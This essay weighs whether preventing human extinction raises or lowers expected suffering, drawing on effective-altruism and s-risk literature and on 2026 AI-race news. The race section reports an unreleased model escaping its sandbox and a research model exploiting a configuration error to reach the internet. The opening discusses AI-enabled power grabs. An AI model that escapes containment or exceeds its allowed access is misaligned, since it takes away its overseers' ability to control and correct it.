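AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running, and many of them can refuse. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might need far fewer people if AI systems could do that work. An AI that reliably followed orders would be more useful to them than one that pursued its own goals. Progress in alignment could therefore make an AI takeover less likely but a takeover by people using AI more likely, unless something limited whose orders the AI would follow.

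The people who seized power would presumably want to survive, so extinction would be less likely after they succeeded than during the attempt. How much suffering followed would depend on their values. A kind dictator might prevent s-risks that a divided world would not, but Althaus and Baumann note that malevolent traits often go with an obsession with power, so the people most likely to attempt a coup would probably be more malevolent than average.

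### The AI race in late 2026

Baumann lists competitive pressure under a lack of prevention, because developers in a race have reason to skimp on safety. Skipping safety tests could let a misaligned AI kill everyone. Rushing would also leave them less time to protect digital minds or to design AIs that bargain safely. A race can start without a war or catastrophe, and by 2026 the leading AI companies were openly complaining about the one they were in.

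*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July, high-ranking employees of several companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement to give customers slower progress. Lawyers used the July statement as evidence against the companies.

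The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but the employees said competition made that hard. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but they give companies a reason to be careful about making firm promises to one another.

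Individual companies have paused frontier training. OpenAI did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training restarted on October 1 (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

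Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a particular incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main voluntary step. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

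According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models are seldom more than 6 to 12 months behind them. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, or roughly 12–23% of the lead over China. That is a real setback for a single company, and it might even make the world more dangerous if a less careful rival overtakes it.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on November 9. The post still concludes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also promised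 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, but Anthropic itself decides what counts as that research and what counts as safety work.

A deeper objection is that Anthropic is still racing. It hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its responsible practices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages others to pursue it, and that a company could set a good example from second place. That is a fair reply to the claim that safety requires being first, but it is less clear that rivals would copy a company that had fallen far behind.

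On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, other companies asked for limits too. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes their proposals:

- Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases.
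- Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold.
- Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact under which humans would always control AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

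Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the main American agreement at the White House on September 29. It is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

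Auditors might find a dangerous flaw before a model escapes, which would reduce both risks. But a company could meet every milestone on time and keep racing, because none requires it to delay training or stop a release. The milestones also don't cover the treatment of digital minds.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either may build.

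After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump has said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make.

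Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Even if both governments keep their word, requiring a human to approve an attack would guard against a machine's mistake but not a reckless or malevolent leader.

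## Does preventing extinction raise or lower expected suffering?

Preventing human extinction from a cause other than AI probably raises expected suffering if it changes nothing else, because humanity has to survive to create suffering on an astronomical scale. People can accept this and still think preventing extinction is extremely valuable, since they may expect the same future to contain far more happiness and think the happiness makes it worthwhile. Whether the future would be worth the suffering is a moral question, separate from the empirical question of how much suffering survival would lead to.

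In practice, efforts to prevent extinction also change other things. They may improve relations between countries or prevent smaller catastrophes, which could lower expected suffering enough to reverse the first answer.

### Gloor's four futures

Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* shows how people can agree on what is likely to happen and still disagree about what to work on. It compares four futures that last equally long:

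- **Business as usual:** Earth stays as it is, with its poverty, disease, factory farms and short-lived wild animals, and nobody settles space.
- **Astronomical suffering:** A civilisation settles space and almost everyone in it is miserable. Nine in ten beings suffer moderately, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably.
- **Small paradise:** Technology abolishes suffering and everyone is always happy, but only on Earth.
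- **Astronomical paradise:** The same happy life spreads across many galaxies.

Nearly everyone would put astronomical suffering last. The disagreement is about the distances between the futures, which the invented scores below illustrate.

| Future | Upside-focused view | Weakly downside-focused view | Strongly downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | −100 | −100 | −100 |
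| Business as usual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small paradise | Just above 0 | Just above 0 | Just above 0 |
| Astronomical paradise | 300 | 50 | Just above 0 |

Suppose three people with these views agree that survival brings a 2% chance of astronomical suffering and a 1% chance of astronomical paradise, and that every other future, including extinction, scores about 0. Survival is then worth +1 to the first person, −1.5 to the second and −2 to the third.

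They would also choose different projects. Moving one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual is worth 1 to each of them. Moving one percentage point from business as usual to astronomical paradise is worth 3 to the first person, 0.5 to the second and almost nothing to the third.

Gloor thinks a future as bad as astronomical suffering is very unlikely, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness. The disagreement therefore matters most for mixed futures, such as a paradise in which 1% of beings live in constant misery. An upside-focused person would rank this future close to a perfect paradise. A weakly downside-focused person would rank it near business as usual, and a strongly downside-focused person would rank it much closer to astronomical suffering.

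Gloor estimates that for a view to count as downside-focused, it must treat reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. With a lower ratio, the priority depends on the details of the view and on forecasts. These ratios are hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to measure happiness against suffering, and presumably nobody has experienced the extremes of either.

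### The case for a positive expected value

In December 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that efforts to prevent extinction have positive expected value on most moral views that judge actions by their consequences. They first imagined present-day humanity spreading through space with its farmed and wild animals. In their model, total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated the total. It became negative when they used the square root of that number, which counts an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human for a thousandth as much instead of a millionth, so that suffering wild animals dominated. They concluded that extrapolating from the present does not show whether settling space would be good.

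Their main argument is that powerful future people would deliberately create much more happiness than suffering. Those people might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they might care about something we find neutral. They are much less likely to want exactly what we would most dislike, because kindness is more common than sadism.

This effort, like Carl Shulman's pleasure computers, could matter a great deal even if most people were indifferent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the human body uses only about 20% of its energy for the brain and a tiny fraction for peak experiences, so a mind designed for happiness could be far more efficient.

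This argument can succeed even when suffering rises. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources and spends 1 unit on blissful minds and 0.025 units on tormented ones. Both kinds of mind are designed to produce 1,000 units of feeling per unit of resources, and everything else the civilisation does produces 1 unit of suffering per unit. The total is 1,000 units of happiness and about 124 units of suffering.

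Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would be glad that humanity survived, but someone who gives suffering more than about eight times as much weight as happiness would not, even if they accepted all the same numbers. If extinction would have left the universe empty, both would agree that survival added 124 units of suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then add the benefits of preventing smaller catastrophes, which they guess are about half as important in the long term as the benefits of preventing extinction. They expect many of the same efforts to also promote peace and cooperation. They conclude that the value of preventing extinction ranges from neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others. For the most sceptical view they consider, which focuses strongly on avoiding harm, they describe narrow efforts against extinction as "somewhat unexciting or neutral".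 Even if this optimistic case is right, people who care mainly about suffering therefore have little reason to prioritise preventing extinction, except where AI is the cause.

### Would survivors relieve more suffering than they create?

Survival could lower suffering if the universe already contained a great deal of it and people went out to relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the possible effect using what they call "wild guesses", and counted only the resources that future people would spend on deliberately helping or harming others.

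- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things we would care about after reflection.
- If it does, people would use 25% of their altruistic resources to relieve harm that already exists.
- People would spend 40 times as much on altruism as on its opposite.

The share that creates new harm is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the share that relieves existing harm is 0.20 × 0.25 × 39/40, or about 4.9%. If both uses are equally efficient, survivors would relieve about twice as much suffering as they created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound because people might run out of existing suffering to relieve.

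In a 2021 critique of their article, Anthony DiGiovanni accepted the rest of this calculation for the sake of argument, but he thought the ratio of 40 to 1 was too optimistic and allowed at most 10 to 1. New harm then rises to 10% and relief falls to 4.5%, so survivors would create more than twice as much suffering as they relieved. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and nobody has data that could show whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower.

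DiGiovanni mainly questions what future people would regard as help. Cultures that value having descendants tend to outlast those that do not, so the people who settle space will probably favour creating more life. They might fill a planet with animals with good intentions and still cause a great deal of extreme suffering. DiGiovanni also points out that someone in 1921 could have correctly predicted moral progress but missed the growth of factory farming.

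Another weakness of both ratios is that they count deliberate harm but leave out any suffering among new worker programs that people create for their own purposes. In the invented example above, by-products caused about four times as much suffering as deliberate torment. If anything similar were true of a real civilisation, its rescue efforts would have to be much larger to make up for the harm.

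Wild animals are a more concrete case. Humans might one day end wild animal suffering on Earth, but DiGiovanni considers a one-in-a-million chance that they would spread wildlife, or detailed simulations of it, to the equivalent of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals, enough to cancel the benefit even if humans had ended all such suffering on Earth.

### Can happiness make up for torment?

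DiGiovanni also disputes the moral premise that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. His main example is the "Very Repugnant Conclusion", from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which can be illustrated with two worlds. In the first, a billion people each have a welfare of +100 and never suffer. In the second, ten billion people are in torment, at −100 each, and 1.2 trillion people have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. On a view that simply adds up welfare, the second world is better because its total is 200 billion, compared with 100 billion for the first.

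Giving suffering ten times as much weight would not avoid this result, because we could add more people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni argues it is plausible that some suffering is so intense that no amount of happiness can compensate for it.

The view that nothing can compensate for such suffering also has the uncomfortable consequence that a mediocre world without it is better than a near-perfect world with a tiny chance of a single case. DiGiovanni acknowledges this, but replies that views that put no limit on the value of happiness have a similar problem with tiny probabilities, since a tiny chance of enough bliss could outweigh certain agony. Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy every principle in a set that each seem obvious, so both sides have to give up something plausible.

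People who reject this moral argument might still be less optimistic than Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Many think that a good life needs several things together, such as friendship, freedom and knowledge, but that intense pain alone is enough to make a life bad. If they are right, a civilisation that failed to provide some of these things could produce very little of value and still cause a lot of suffering.

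DiGiovanni argued that the expected value of preventing extinction is not reliably positive and that reducing s-risks is a better use of effort. He agreed that greater cooperation would be good, but said that people who want it should promote it directly. He did not conclude that anyone should want humanity to die out, and he opposed any attempt to make extinction more likely, partly because such an attempt could cause catastrophes that leave survivors and would discredit the effort to reduce suffering.

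In 2022 Pilz, Bergman and colleagues added to the criticism with *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can. They wrote the report for a "red-teaming" challenge, in which participants look for flaws in an influential argument, so they had committed to the critical side before doing most of their research. They were also fairly new to the subject. The report ends with each author's estimate of the chance that preventing extinction has positive expected value.

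| Author's judgement | Chance that the value is positive |
|---|---|
| First author | 85% |
| Second author, for a button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else | 30% |
| Second author, for real efforts taken together | 75% |
| Third author, assuming classical utilitarianism | 55% |
| Fourth author | 50% |
| Fifth author, for extinction caused by AI | 95% |
| Fifth author, for other causes | 75% |

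These are personal guesses about overall value, not estimates of how likely suffering was to fall. The most informative answers came from the second author, who thought the button was probably harmful but real efforts to prevent extinction were probably good, largely because work on AI alignment also reduces s-risks.

### Could later generations make a better decision?

Perhaps nobody needs to resolve these disputes yet. People a few centuries from now should know more about consciousness, the universe and ethics than we do. If they decide that colonizing space would be bad, they can choose not to do it, but extinction is irreversible. The benefit of leaving them this choice is called option value. Gloor reports that some people think option value makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views only a 1–20% chance of being right.

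Gloor replies that option value is least useful in the futures that most need it. If thoughtful, compassionate people controlled the future and were willing to change their minds, they would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from futures where events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree with him on this, although they are more optimistic about the future. They illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of settling space. In their example, the people in control may be good or indifferent, and careful reflection may lead us to a view focused on avoiding harm or to a more balanced one. Each of the four combinations has a 25% chance.

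| View we would hold after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on avoiding harm | −100 | −10 if they settle space, 0 if they stay at home |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The option to stay at home raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. It removes the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100. In this example, raising the chance that good people are in control from 50% to just under 53% would produce the same gain.

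To use the option well, future people would also need better values or a better understanding of the consequences than we have. They would have to resist the economic rewards of expansion and stop everyone else from expanding, because a single group could start settling space without permission. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% range from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units and found that option value added only 0.07.

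Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, for three reasons. First, some risk of suffering would remain after a long period of reflection, and people could then reduce it. Second, they might learn something that changes the problem, for example that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere is a greater danger than causing it. The third reason applies to people who are unsure about their values. If most people eventually adopt an upside-focused view, they will probably build more of what that view values, so the future will be better by its standards than it looks today.

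He concludes that option value isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small chance of being right, but that it matters a lot when that chance is fairly large. This seems right, but the option can expire. Nobody could easily call back self-copying spacecraft after launch, or persuade an AI to abandon a goal it had locked in. Survival therefore preserves the choice only if people reflect enough before either happens.

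### The shift from survival to the quality of the future

By 2025 the debate had become more practical. During a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants discussed whether extra effort should go towards preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant thought that survival was probably good, "but not robustly so". Another objected that the two kinds of work overlap, because human extinction is very hard to bring about and most work on global catastrophes also covers other threats. A third argued that most people already want humanity to continue, so altruists should concentrate on preventing a future full of suffering.

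The last argument is about where extra effort would achieve the most, and it doesn't require pessimism about the future. Its weakness is that people can want humanity to survive without paying for the vaccines or treaties that would help it survive.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author, challenges Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, but MacAskill and his co-author doubt that they are. A permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, and groups with different values might divide space between them, so the future's value could fall anywhere between these extremes.

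They describe a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to 0% but make every later period 5% less valuable through authoritarian control. To evaluate it, they divide the effect of an action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. If K₀ is 100, the government gains (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 from greater safety and loses 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 from a worse future. The total effect is −4, but under Bostrom's rule the government should still take the action.

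The same paper shows how someone could become pessimistic about survival without starting from a special concern for suffering. Many people feel that a hundred billion happy people living in peace would be close to the best possible future, and that making this society much larger would add little. But to most people, torment with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, which a single happy planet nearly reaches, but no limit to how bad it can be, the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a chance of that future slightly greater than 1 in 10²² would then make survival bad in expectation.

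MacAskill and his co-author use this result to argue that a ceiling on value cannot support Bostrom's rule, and they do not recommend extinction. But anyone who shares both intuitions would have to accept the pessimistic conclusion, change one of the intuitions, or refuse to decide the matter on such tiny probabilities.

The paper also estimates that an irreversible lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. If so, improving what gets locked in could matter as much as surviving. But improving the future can mean adding happiness as well as preventing misery. Legal protection for digital minds could directly reduce an s-risk, whereas a fairer division of distant galaxies might mostly benefit people who would have been happy anyway. These researchers now put more emphasis on the quality of the future, which brings them closer to people who work on s-risks,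 but the two groups still have different priorities.

### How likely is astronomical suffering?

The numbers in this debate are mostly personal judgements. Gloor guesses that a near-perfect settled future is about 40 times less likely than all settled futures with much less happiness combined. If those were the only possibilities, the near-perfect future would have a 1 in 41 chance, or about 2.4%. The other 97.6% also includes mediocre futures and good but far from perfect ones, so it is not an estimate of s-risk.

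Brauner and Grosse-Holz also use a ratio of 40 to 1, but theirs compares the resources people will spend on altruism and on its opposite, while Gloor's compares the probabilities of different futures. The two ratios therefore don't directly contradict each other. Both could be correct if people mostly meant well but seldom managed to build anything close to a paradise.

Gloor argues that s-risks should be taken seriously even when each scenario looks unlikely, because astronomical suffering could occur in many ways and psychologists have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Ten scenarios with a 1% chance each would have a combined chance of about 9.6% if they were independent, but only 1% if they all happened in exactly the same circumstances. The scenarios in this report are not independent, since one wise and secure government might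 prevent most of them.

Gloor suggests that the severity of disasters may follow a power law, in which a few extreme events cause most of the total harm. If so, several decades without a world war or a global dictatorship would be weak evidence about how likely the worst events are.

Any percentage would also depend on whether the forecaster counted mixed futures as s-risks, because mixed futures seem much more likely than futures with almost no happiness.

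### Why cluelessness weakens every answer

Preventing extinction is hard to judge because there are definite reasons to expect large benefits and definite reasons to expect large harms, and we don't know how to weigh them against each other. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. We can ignore some other uncertainties about the future. For example, saving a stranger's life might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to the birth of a tyrant or of a great doctor, but we have no more reason to expect one than the other.

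In the calculation about rescuing existing victims, for example, relief exceeds new harm by about 2.4 percentage points if the ratio is 40 to 1, but new harm exceeds relief by 5.5 points if it is 10 to 1. Someone with no basis for choosing a ratio within that range cannot say whether survival raises or lowers suffering, even if they accept the other guesses. Averaging the two results gives slightly more new harm than relief, but weighting them equally would be another guess.

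The calculation may also omit a consideration more important than any it includes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people are extrapolating from about 200 years of industrial history to what could be hundreds of millions of years on Earth and much longer in space. Someone who tried this a few centuries ago might not have considered animal suffering or known that there was a universe to settle. The answer could change completely if future discoveries showed that simple physical processes can suffer, or that our universe is a simulation whose operators we can influence.

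One response is to act on our best guess anyway, since doing nothing also has distant consequences. Gloor does this when he tentatively judges that preventing non-AI extinction is unpromising for downside-focused views. Another response is that we cannot rank the options by their distant effects and should choose on other grounds. The first response can make a very weak reason look decisive when the stakes are astronomical. The second leaves the distant future out of the decision, even though most people in this debate think nearly all the value and suffering lie there.

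Cluelessness also affects work on s-risks, because a treaty or a safety technique could have unexpected effects centuries later. But it especially weakens the idea that extinction would be a mercy, because that means accepting the certain deaths of eight billion people for a distant benefit that might turn out to be a harm.

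## Which measures reduce both risks, and which trade them off?

Some measures make extinction less likely and also improve the futures in which people survive. For example, a treaty that averted a nuclear war and left the two sides on better terms could do both. People can support such measures without first deciding whether survival raises or lowers expected suffering. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets lead to astronomical suffering. Preventing extinction adds tickets, while reducing s-risks improves the average quality of the tickets we already hold.

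### Nine measures compared

Nobody has measured how any of these measures affects s-risk, so the entries in the table are judgements. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of each effect, not its size.

| Measure | Extinction risk | S-risk | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing great-power war | Down | Probably down | Less destruction, less hostility and less pressure to race | High for extinction, moderate for s-risk |
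| Slowing AI races | Down | Down | More time for safety tests and for protecting digital minds | Moderate for both |
| Corrigible AI | Down | Probably down | People can correct a flawed goal before it does permanent damage | Moderate for extinction, low for s-risk |
| Research on AI bargaining | Slightly down | Down | Fewer wars and fewer carried-out threats between AIs | Low for extinction, moderate for s-risk |
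| Preventing pandemics | Down | Unclear, perhaps slightly up | More futures reach space, but society may stay more stable | High for extinction, low for s-risk |
| Shelters | Down | Probably up | Recovery becomes more likely but not kinder | Moderate for both |
| Keeping cruel people from power | Slightly down | Down | Fewer reckless gambles and less deliberate cruelty | Low for extinction, moderate for s-risk |
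| Wider moral concern for animals and digital minds | Little change | Probably down | Fewer victims of neglect, though people may create more minds | Low for both |
| Limits on space settlement | Unclear, perhaps up | Down if everyone obeys | Fewer potential victims, but humanity stays on one planet | Low for both |

*Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* similarly argues that cooperation between states and organisations could make nuclear war less likely. Cooperation could also reduce deliberate s-risks by preventing undemocratic government and strengthening respect for human rights. The post is less sure about AI alignment. Alignment work reduces both extinction risk and s-risks from AI, but whenever it prevents extinction, the surviving humans might cause an s-risk themselves.

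### Pandemic prevention

A vaccine that prevented extinction would keep open the futures in which humans cause astronomical suffering, but the increase in s-risk would be fairly small. Suppose Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics referred entirely to extinction. Eliminating that risk would make human-caused astronomical suffering about 3.4% more likely. The vaccine would cancel this increase if it also made a surviving civilisation about 3.3% less likely to cause astronomical suffering.

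How governments prevent pandemics could therefore decide whether s-risk rises or falls. Rivals that share virus samples and early warnings practise trusting each other. Secret research on dangerous viruses could make them more suspicious, and a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent.

As another response, Gloor suggests in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that someone who supports extinction prevention but takes downside-focused views seriously could offset some of the expected harm by also supporting targeted work on s-risks, for example in AI.

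### Limits on space settlement

A permanent ban on space settlement would prevent most s-risks if everyone obeyed it, but it would keep humanity on a single planet, where one disaster could kill everyone. If only cautious governments obeyed the ban, it might be worse than no ban, because only the less cautious would settle space.

Even a ban that everyone obeyed could increase suffering, because a civilisation able to cause vast suffering could also prevent it. For example, it could settle space that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise have taken. Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann make this argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, and note that most discussions of s-risks consider only how much suffering humanity might cause.

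Vinding and Baumann compare civilisations' effects on suffering to individual people's effects on animals. The average person may add to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people greatly reduce it through campaigning, and a few who enjoy cruelty probably add far more than average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how large the effects in either direction could be. Vinding and Baumann expect humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents, but they think there is a significant chance that it will prevent a great deal.

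Estimates by Lukas Finnveden show how a ban on human space settlement could fail. On his assumptions, other civilisations will already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time humanity's descendants arrive. If humans stayed at home, other civilisations would eventually settle about 70% of the remainder too. So out of every 100 reachable galaxies, humans would settle 5 without a ban, and others would take about 3.5 of those 5 with one.

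If every civilisation caused 1 unit of suffering per galaxy, a ban would reduce the total in those five galaxies from 5 to 3.5. If humans caused only 0.7 units per galaxy, the total would be 3.5 with or without the ban. If they caused less than that, the ban would increase suffering.

Finnveden's estimates depend on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that treats our own existence as evidence for a universe with many observers. Anyone who rejects it may expect far fewer aliens, in which case a ban would prevent more suffering. Improving humanity's values and ability to cooperate would help whether or not aliens exist, and Vinding and Baumann tentatively conclude that it is safer than pushing for settlement.

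A temporary limit on space settlement looks better than a permanent one. A delay of thousands of years would only slightly reduce the total happiness possible, and people could use the time to agree on rules before settlement began.

### Wider moral concern

Teaching people to care about animals and digital minds would probably prevent a lot of suffering that comes from neglect, but people who care about a kind of being often want more of them to exist. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding considers wider concern an urgent goal but quotes Tomasik's warning that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, partly because they pay too little attention to how much the animals suffer there.

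People who came to value digital minds might likewise create more of them. Suppose wider concern halved the share of digital minds that suffer, from 2% to 1%, but led people to create three times as many minds. The number of suffering minds would then rise by half.

An AI that cares about suffering can also be threatened with it, so an AI that cares about more kinds of minds is open to more threats. Research on surrogate goals, which aim to make threats harmless if they fail and are carried out, could therefore make it safer to give AI systems wider moral concern.

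One alternative is to promote concern for suffering specifically, since people who focused on it would be less tempted to fill space with new minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this could backfire too. Opponents might respond by promoting the opposite values, which would waste both sides' efforts. Some converts might also make things worse by taking drastic action based on a crude forecast. The organisation recommends raising neglected arguments in ways that open-minded people with other views would welcome, and teaching caution alongside those arguments.

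### Other ways to backfire

Safety measures can encourage people to take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* discusses this problem in AI development. Suppose a company keeps making its AI more capable until the chance of catastrophe reaches 5%. Researchers then find a way to make AI easier to correct, which halves the risk at every level of capability. If the company then raises capability until the risk is 5% again, the research has made the AI more capable but no safer. In some cases the extra risk-taking more than cancels the benefit. A more capable AI could also cause more suffering if something went wrong, so making AI easier to correct would be more useful alongside a limit on capability.

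An agreement to slow AI races could put the least careful developer in the lead if that developer refused to join. It could also concentrate power if it allowed only a few companies to continue. But cooperation between companies could make conflict between their AIs less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AIs from separate companies might have incompatible standards for bargaining, which could lead to conflict. Companies that worked together could give their AIs compatible standards.

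Research on bargaining could help AIs make credible threats as well as promises. Tests to keep cruel people out of office might miss the most manipulative candidates, and a ruler who controlled the tests could use them to exclude rivals. Efforts to prevent war could fail if one side mistook the other's restraint for weakness. Shelters might make leaders more willing to risk a war they expected to survive.

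Ajantaival warns against premature action, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does, and recommends keeping many risk factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate one completely. For example, a world government might end AI races altogether, but doing so by watching everyone and crushing dissent would make a permanent dictatorship more likely.

### Knutsson's argument from consent

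The comparison so far has been about consequences. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, asks when it is acceptable to expose someone else to a risk. An old hermit with no family may risk drowning for the pleasure of a swim, because nobody else bears the risk. Several features make a risk much harder to justify:

- The possible harm is very great.
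- The people who face the risk have not consented to it.
- Someone else would get the benefit.
- The people who make the decision would benefit from it themselves.
- The benefit is "pure", which means that it does not reduce anything bad.

Knutsson illustrates the last point with a car journey. Suppose a driver hurries to hospital with an injured passenger who will otherwise be in chronic pain. The slightly greater danger to pedestrians seems acceptable, but it would not be if the driver were hurrying only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

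Large-scale space settlement could have every feature on the list. Future beings cannot consent, and some might suffer more intensely than anyone can today. Good and bad futures would also have such different histories that different people would exist in each, so the victims of a bad future would never have had a chance at the happiness that supposedly justified the risk. Happiness for beings who would otherwise not have existed would be a pure benefit. Knutsson sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet, so in his view filling one with happy beings would solve no problem.

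Knutsson concludes that people should generally take only those measures against extinction that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. He still thinks we should treat involuntary extinction like any other event that kills many people against their will, and that ten billion deaths are worse than ten million.

He thinks that helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences could reduce both risks. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future aggressors, though it could backfire if it drew a nuclear power into the war. He also favours encouraging compassion, caution and contentment. People who think a life free of severe harm is good enough may feel less need to fill the universe with new beings.

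### Objections to Knutsson's argument

The interests of people alive now are the strongest reason to doubt Knutsson's conclusion. Saving them from a deadly virus prevents suffering and involuntary death, so it is not a pure benefit and is more like the drive to hospital than the drive for pleasure. Knutsson agrees that these deaths matter, but he finds something selfish about a group that protects itself by exposing future beings to greater danger.

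That charge seems too harsh. People who try to prevent a pandemic are usually trying to protect others as well as themselves. A doctor who saves a child's life also makes it possible for that child's descendants to suffer, but few people would call the doctor selfish. Knutsson's argument is much stronger against projects whose main benefit is a larger future population, such as rapid space settlement, than against vaccines.

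Preventing extinction may not count as imposing a risk. Storing explosives in a block of flats directly endangers the neighbours, whereas developing a vaccine only makes it possible for other people, perhaps thousands of years later, to do harm. Knutsson acknowledges that it is not always clear what counts as imposing a risk, but the cases he discusses are mostly omissions, such as deciding not to have a child.

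Other critics would reject Knutsson's view of the benefits. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to create far more happiness than suffering, and anyone who thinks creating happy lives is important will see the absence of such lives as a serious loss. Survivors might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, in which case the benefits would not be pure. Knutsson could reply that people who never exist cannot miss being happy, whereas the victims of a terrible future would suffer.

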